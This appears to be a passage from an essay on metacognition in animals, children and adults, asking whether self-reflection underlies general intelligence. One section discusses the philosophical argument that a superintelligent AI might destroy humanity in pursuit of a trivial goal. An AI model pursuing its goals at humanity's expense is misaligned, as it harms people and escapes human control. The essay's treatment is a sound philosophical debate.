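*Simian Selves* describes Gallup's work with four wild-born chimpanzees at a research centre. They first reacted to a mirror as if the reflection were another chimpanzee, but after a few days they used it to groom parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see. Gallup then anaesthetised them and painted one eyebrow ridge and the opposite ear with a red dye that they could not feel or smell. When they next saw themselves in the mirror, they touched the marks. In *Chimpanzees* (1970), Gallup reported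 that monkeys did not seem able to do this. He called the result "the first experimental demonstration of a self-concept in a subhuman form" (quoted in Nautilus' *What Do Animals See in a Mirror*).

Other animals have since passed the mirror test. *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size* (2024) lists great apes, dolphins, elephants, magpies and cleaner fish, which are small reef fish that eat parasites off larger ones. Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023) checked the cleaner fish result with photographs in *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*. Fish that had never seen a mirror attacked pictures of themselves and of strangers. After passing the mirror test, they attacked pictures of themselves less, even when their own face was on a stranger's body, but they still attacked pictures of a stranger's face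 on their own body.

*Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish* (Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothesis that full self-awareness evolved only once, in the common ancestor of the great apes. If that is true, the fish must be doing something simpler than recognising themselves. That may be right, but then the chimpanzees may have been doing something simpler too.

Passing the mirror test shows that an animal can connect its reflection with its own body, which is roughly what John Perry failed to do in his supermarket mirror example. It does not show that the animal knows anything about its own thoughts. If a cleaner fish can pass, whatever the test measures is not enough to make intelligence general.

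### Monkeys that decline a memory test

In 2001 the psychologist Robert Hampton tested whether monkeys know when they have forgotten something. A rhesus monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, could either take a memory test or decline it and get a less attractive food for certain. The test was to find the picture among several others, and a correct answer won a favourite food. On some trials Hampton made the monkey take the test.

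Suppose a monkey remembers the picture 60% of the time and otherwise guesses among four pictures. If it has to take every test, it gets 60% right from memory and another 10% by luck. If it declines tests at random, it still gets 70% right on the ones it takes. But if it declines half the tests on which it has forgotten the picture, it takes 80 of every 100 tests and gets 65 right, or 81%. A monkey that does better on the tests it chooses than on the ones it has to take must be using some cue that correlates with whether it remembers.

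Hampton's monkeys did better on the tests they chose. They also declined more often after a long wait and when he had shown them no picture. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* reports a test of an Arctic fox and also describes a study in which monkeys bet on their answers. They saw six pictures one after another, found one of them among nine, and then touched a symbol for high or low confidence. High confidence earned a large reward for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, while low confidence always earned a small reward. The monkeys chose high confidence more often after right answers. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (2018), researchers extended the method to a more complex kind of memory, remembering which event came first.

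Hampton (2019) concludes that monkeys are sometimes metacognitive, and that some of their metacognition seems to depend on introspection. Peter Carruthers and the psychologist David Williams disagree in *Comparative Metacognition* (2019), where they distinguish the thought "the left-hand line is longer" from "I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer". Only the second is about the thinker's own mind. They think a monkey needs only thoughts of the first kind, held more or less firmly, and a sense of how risky each choice is.

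One example is a task in which monkeys compare two lines or patterns. A right answer earns food, a wrong one brings a short, boring wait, and the monkey can skip to the next trial instead of answering. Suppose the food is worth 1 to a monkey, the wait is worth −0.3 and skipping is worth 0. A monkey that has no idea which of two answers is right can expect 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35 from guessing, so it should guess. With six possible answers it can expect about −0.08, so it should skip. Capuchin monkeys behaved this way. With two answers they rarely made good use of the option to skip, which some researchers took as a sign that they lack metacognition, but with six they began to do so. Macaques skip hard questions even with two answers, as they would if they minded the wait more.

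This account has to explain where the monkey's estimate of risk comes from. In Hampton's experiment, the monkeys had to decide before the test pictures appeared, so they could not have judged the difficulty from the pictures and must have relied on the state of their memory. Carruthers and Williams can answer that a weak memory makes success seem unlikely without the monkey noticing that its memory is weak. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, describe this as the difference between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. They also cite studies of monkeys with an impaired part of the prefrontal cortex, which behaved as if they did not know things they did know. This suggests that remembering something and judging whether one remembers it depend on partly different processes, which is hard to explain if a monkey's caution comes only from a weak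 memory.

Carruthers and Williams also cite their own experiment with people, who did a version of the monkeys' task and rated their confidence in words. If both tasks drew on the same self-monitoring, people who did well on one should have done well on the other, but the correlation was close to zero. Autistic adults did as well as others on the skipping task and worse at judging their confidence. Together, these results are fair evidence that the skipping task doesn't measure what people do when they say "I'm not sure". The near-zero correlation is less persuasive by itself, since self-monitoring scores are often too unreliable to correlate with other measures.

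### Apes that check their evidence

Besides declining tests, great apes look for information they lack. In one common experiment, someone hides food in one of several tubes, either in view of the ape or behind a screen, and the ape can bend down and look inside before choosing. Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans all look more often when they have not seen where the food went. Subias and colleagues point out that when looking takes more effort, apes cut back on unnecessary looks but still make most of the necessary ones.

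Carruthers and Williams would explain this by curiosity. Someone curious about new neighbours has a question in mind, such as who they are, and the question is about the neighbours. A hungry ape could likewise have the question "where is the food?" without thinking "I don't know where the food is".

Experiments with conflicting evidence are harder to explain in this way. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* (2022), participants chose the larger of two rewards and then saw both through lenses that could make the smaller one look larger. When the second view contradicted their choice, apes and five-year-old children looked into the reward boxes from above before choosing again, while three-year-olds did not. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024), chimpanzees could swap a cup they had chosen for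 a smaller but certain reward, and they did so more often when they had not seen where the food went.

Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, gave chimpanzees evidence that food was in one place and then evidence that it was in another. The animals kept to their first choice when the new evidence was weaker and tended to change it when the new evidence was stronger. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026) describes a further experiment with 22 chimpanzees, in which the new evidence did not favour the other place at all:

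- Some chimpanzees chose a box because they could see food through blurry glass. The experimenter then showed them that the glass had a picture of an apple stuck to it.
- Others chose a box because it rattled, and the experimenter then took a stone out of it.
- In comparison trials the glass was clear, or the object was a leaf, which could not have made the noise.

The chimpanzees switched to the other box more often after seeing the picture or the stone. The stone only removed a reason to think the food was in the first box, without showing that it was elsewhere. *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* (2025) makes the same distinction between evidence about the world and evidence that one's other evidence is misleading, and it treats only the first as something creatures can respond to without reflection. Two-year-old children, dogs and pigs also respond to unreliable evidence, but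 *Nonverbal Rationality?* (2025) found that they do so unselectively.

Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees evaluate their evidence by reflecting on it. Their results are good evidence that chimpanzees keep track of why they expect to find food somewhere, but I don't think they show reflection. A chimpanzee may simply think "that noise was the stone", which is a thought about the noise and the stone rather than about its own beliefs.

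This is a problem for the argument from human difference whether or not apes reflect on their reasons. If they do, reflection isn't unique to humans, and something else must explain why apes don't build bridges. If they don't, they still check, bet and change their minds sensibly, which makes reflection look less necessary for flexible thinking. The best reply is that humans reflect far more, and in words. But humans also have language, long childhoods and thousands of years of other people's discoveries, and comparing species cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of reflection.

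### When children report their thoughts and conflicting wants

Children acquire these abilities one at a time, which gives another way to separate the abilities. Most children recognise themselves in a mirror by about age two. At three they can use a picture scale to rate their confidence in a judgment about what they have seen, and their ratings are somewhat more accurate than chance. At about four they start to say that they used to believe something false. John Flavell found that even after that, they make gross errors about what they have just been thinking.

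Understanding conflicting desires comes later still. In 2005 Paul Bloom and two colleagues asked children aged four to seven, and adults, about people who act against their own desires, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Only the adults could explain such behaviour well. The children did not reliably pick the right kind of explanation even when given several to choose from, and the researchers concluded that people do not understand these conflicts until they are at least seven. The children were explaining other people's behaviour, so some may have noticed conflicts in themselves earlier.

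By then, children have learned a language, worked out how all sorts of objects and people behave, and solved many problems that nobody had shown them how to solve. In a study by Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern, second-graders even found an arithmetic shortcut before they could report it. A good deal of flexible problem solving therefore comes before accurate introspection and before any grasp of conflicting wants, which is evidence against the strong claim that it requires them. They may still add something, because reasoning and self-monitoring both keep improving through adolescence, and either could be helping the other.

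### Reporting confidence to other people

Skilled typists slow down slightly after hitting a wrong key, even when they don't know they have made a mistake. Much self-monitoring in people and other animals is automatic in this way. Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014) argue in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* that people can also report what they monitor so that other people can use it. One person's brain can use its own signals of uncertainty directly but has no access to anyone else's, so two people hunting a rabbit do better if one can say "I've got a clear view of it".

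The best evidence comes from experiments that Bahador Bahrami and colleagues published in 2010. Two people each judged which of two brief displays contained a patch with slightly stronger contrast, and talked it over when they disagreed. Bahrami's group explained the results with a model in which each person reports how many standard deviations their impression is from neutral, and the pair goes with the stronger impression. If s₁ and s₂ measure how sensitive the two people are, the sensitivity of the pair is

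s = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

This is because adding the two reports sums their signals but increases the noise only by a factor of √2. Suppose each person alone has a sensitivity of 1 and is right 84% of the time. Together they have a sensitivity of 1.41 and are right 92% of the time. If one person's sensitivity is only 0.3, the pair's is 0.92 and they are right 82% of the time, which is worse than the better observer alone. In this model, the pair outperforms its better member only if the weaker observer has more than about 41% of the stronger one's sensitivity.

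The experiments fitted this pattern. When two people had similar ability, the pair did better than either person alone, as long as they could talk, even if nobody told them which answers were right. When their abilities were very different, the pair did worse than its better member. So people can exchange useful information about their own uncertainty, though they do not allow enough for differences in ability.

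Shea and colleagues go further and suggest that this kind of reporting evolved for cooperation, and that people only later came to use it to control their own thinking. They call the evidence limited. Joint decisions show that reports are useful in groups, but a trait can be useful for something it did not evolve for. They also predict that stopping people from discussing their confidence should harm a new joint task in a way that stopping them from discussing the task itself would not. Testing that prediction would be a better test of their proposal.

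### Learning what a feeling of certainty means

Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowing Ourselves Together*, add that people learn much of their reportable metacognition from others. They say a child has to learn to tell uncertainty apart from other feelings, such as fear, to understand what it indicates, and to express it in a way that others understand. They suggest that peek-a-boo may help with the first skill, because it gives a baby alternating moments of certainty and uncertainty with different words for each.

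Adults can relearn what such feelings indicate. People usually judge a statement that is easy to read as more likely to be true. But when experimenters showed them false statements that were easy to read and true ones that were hard to read, they began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. Children taking multiple-choice tests similarly learn from teachers to reread a question that seems too easy. In another experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to mindfulness meditation training or nutrition advice, and those who had meditated became better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones in a memory test.

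There is less evidence on how people acquire these skills. Students in the United States, Australia and New Zealand express more confidence than students in Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan, but Heyes and colleagues knew of no research on whether cultures differ in how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Nor had anyone compared twins to find out how far that ability is inherited. The experiments mostly show that people who already have feelings of certainty can learn to interpret them differently. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* (2012) speculates more boldly that what people can report about their own minds begins as a blank slate, which other people help to fill in.

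In November 2026 the philosopher John Dorsch introduced a book on the same subject, *Origins and Future of Self-Knowledge*. In *How do we know what we know?*, Dorsch (2026) describes a person who points a stranger towards the post office and is then asked, "Are you sure?" To answer, the person has to recognise that their belief may be false. Dorsch argues that feelings of doubt and confidence depend partly on the body, and that people learn from others' questions and corrections that their beliefs need reasons. He thinks successful self-regulation does not explain this, since a system can correct its behaviour without holding itself to any standard of truth.

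Dorsch's account seems a good description of what apes may lack, and Gallup found an early hint of its social part. Chimpanzees that had grown up in isolation did not recognise themselves in mirrors, and in *Self-Recognition in Primates* he took his results to support the view that a self-concept develops through contact with others. But Dorsch's account, like the 2020 article, explains where self-knowledge comes from, and it is a further claim that self-knowledge makes people good at solving new problems.

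Culture might link self-reflection to general intelligence. People can solve many kinds of problems because they inherit methods that no one could invent in a lifetime. If passing on those methods required people to think explicitly about what they know, much of the generality of human intelligence would depend on metacognition. If choosing whom to copy also takes explicit thought, people should do it worse when they have to keep something else in mind. *Limited evidence for executive function load impairing selective copying* (2021) tested this prediction and found only limited evidence for it.

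Heyes and colleagues compare explicit metacognition to reading, which also uses older parts of the brain for a purpose that people must learn from others. Reading greatly extends what people can think about, but people were intelligent enough to invent it before they could read. If people learn to reflect as they learn to read, reflection has probably extended a general intelligence that humans already had.

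### Questioning one's aims

The argument about goals depends less on experiments. A chess program can find excellent moves but cannot wonder whether to play chess. One might think that any agent with fixed aims is in the same position, however many kinds of problems it can solve.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a version of this argument in "Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality" (2022), which criticises the claim that a superintelligent machine might destroy humanity in pursuit of some trivial goal. The claim assumes that machines will overtake humans in general intelligence, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the *orthogonality thesis*). Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" means something different in each assumption. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill at finding means to given goals. But humans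 can also ask whether their goals are worth pursuing, and a machine that surpassed them in general intelligence could do so too.

The usual reply is that skill at achieving goals can vary independently of which goals an agent chooses. Harry Frankfurt's rational wanton plans brilliantly without caring which of its desires it acts on. Someone may also understand every argument against a goal and keep it, as a smoker can write a convincing essay against smoking and continue to smoke. An agent could thus reason very well about goals when given that task, and never change its own.

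Both sides may be right, because being able to reason about aims is different from being moved by the result. An agent that could not consider whether an aim was worthwhile would have a less general intelligence in that respect, since people often face that question. But a more general intelligence would not necessarily revise its aims, or revise them for the better. If "better" means better by the agent's other aims, the agent is still reasoning about means. If it means that some aims really are more worthwhile, the argument relies on a claim about value that many philosophers reject.

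People often solve problems by changing their intermediate goals. In the chessboard puzzle, the solver succeeded by giving up on placing 31 dominoes and asking whether it could be done, but still wanted to settle the puzzle. Changing an intermediate goal takes flexibility, and it is much more common than asking whether one should care about puzzles. Müller and Cannon's argument therefore supports including reflection on aims in a full list of human abilities, but gives little reason to think that the other abilities depend on it.

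### Machines that solve problems without clear evidence of introspection

Recent AI systems let researchers ask whether solving hard problems requires introspection. Stephen Fleming, who studies metacognition, wrote in December 2026 of "staggering advances in mathematics" by AI. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, observes that the everyday idea of intelligence as solving problems and making decisions does not usually include metacognition, and treats it as a distinct ability that researchers can test. Researchers dispute whether AI models have it. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) reports that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic injected "thoughts" into language models, which could sometimes detect and describe them. Another group reported in 2026 that models could predict which of two conflicting pieces of information had more influence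 inside them. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that simple programs could predict this equally well from the input alone, and that four models often reported an injection when the researchers had only changed the prompt. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, list metacognition among the abilities that current training instils poorly and AI tests rarely measure.

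If these systems solve hard problems without introspection, then introspection is not necessary in principle, at least for problems of that kind. Whether they introspect is disputed, so this conclusion is provisional, and it would leave open whether they need some simpler monitoring of their progress. We could also infer little about people from it. A pocket calculator can multiply without having learned times tables, but this doesn't show that schoolchildren can. People can hold only a few items in mind at once, learn from far fewer examples and tire easily, so they may need to notice that a method is failing in situations where a machine could try a thousand other methods.

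### Whether second thoughts are better than first ones

Much of the appeal of these arguments comes from the idea that reflection lets people stand back from their beliefs and desires and correct them. In *On Reflection* (2012), Hilary Kornblith argues that philosophers have greatly overestimated reflection's ability to do this. Someone who worries that their beliefs may be unreliable might accept only those that survive reflection. But reflection produces further beliefs, such as "my reasons for this are good", by processes that are just as capable of error, so these beliefs need checking for the same reason.

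Kornblith adds that reflection can be worse than useless. Someone who asks why they hold a belief often invents a plausible reason, as shoppers did when Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked them to explain their choice of stockings. The belief is no more likely to be true, but the person is more confident in it and thinks they have examined it carefully.

Reflection can improve someone's answers even if some of their doubts are mistaken and some of their second attempts fail. Suppose someone gets 80 of 100 answers right the first time. On reflection, they doubt 12 of their 20 wrong answers and 8 of their 80 right ones, then rework the 20 they doubted. If they get 80% of those right, they end up with 88 right answers, made up of 72 they left alone and 16 they reworked.

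But the gain depends on the second attempt not repeating the errors of the first. If the person reworks each doubtful answer in the same way and makes the same mistake, they still have 80 right answers, and now believe that they have checked them. If they doubt right and wrong answers equally often, they also stay at 80, even with a fresh attempt. Kornblith's argument is therefore a strong objection to the idea that reflection is reliable because it is reflection, but it does not show that reflection never helps, and he does not claim that. Experiments on how much it helps have had varied results. Reconsidering their retirement choices made the Cornell students more consistent, while giving reasons made the jam tasters' judgments worse.

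Other philosophers reply that reflection matters instead because a person who can say why they believe something takes responsibility for it in a way that a dog or an infant can't. This is close to what Dorsch means by holding beliefs to a standard of truth. It may explain what makes someone answerable for their beliefs, but it doesn't show that reflection helps them solve problems, since a person can be answerable for a wrong solution as well as a right one.

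Talking to someone else avoids part of Kornblith's problem, because another person is less likely to make the same mistake. Bahrami's pairs did better together than either member did alone when both were about equally good at the task, even though each person could judge only their own uncertainty, and did so imperfectly. A person working alone can get some of the same benefit by rereading a proof the next morning or checking the answer with a different method.
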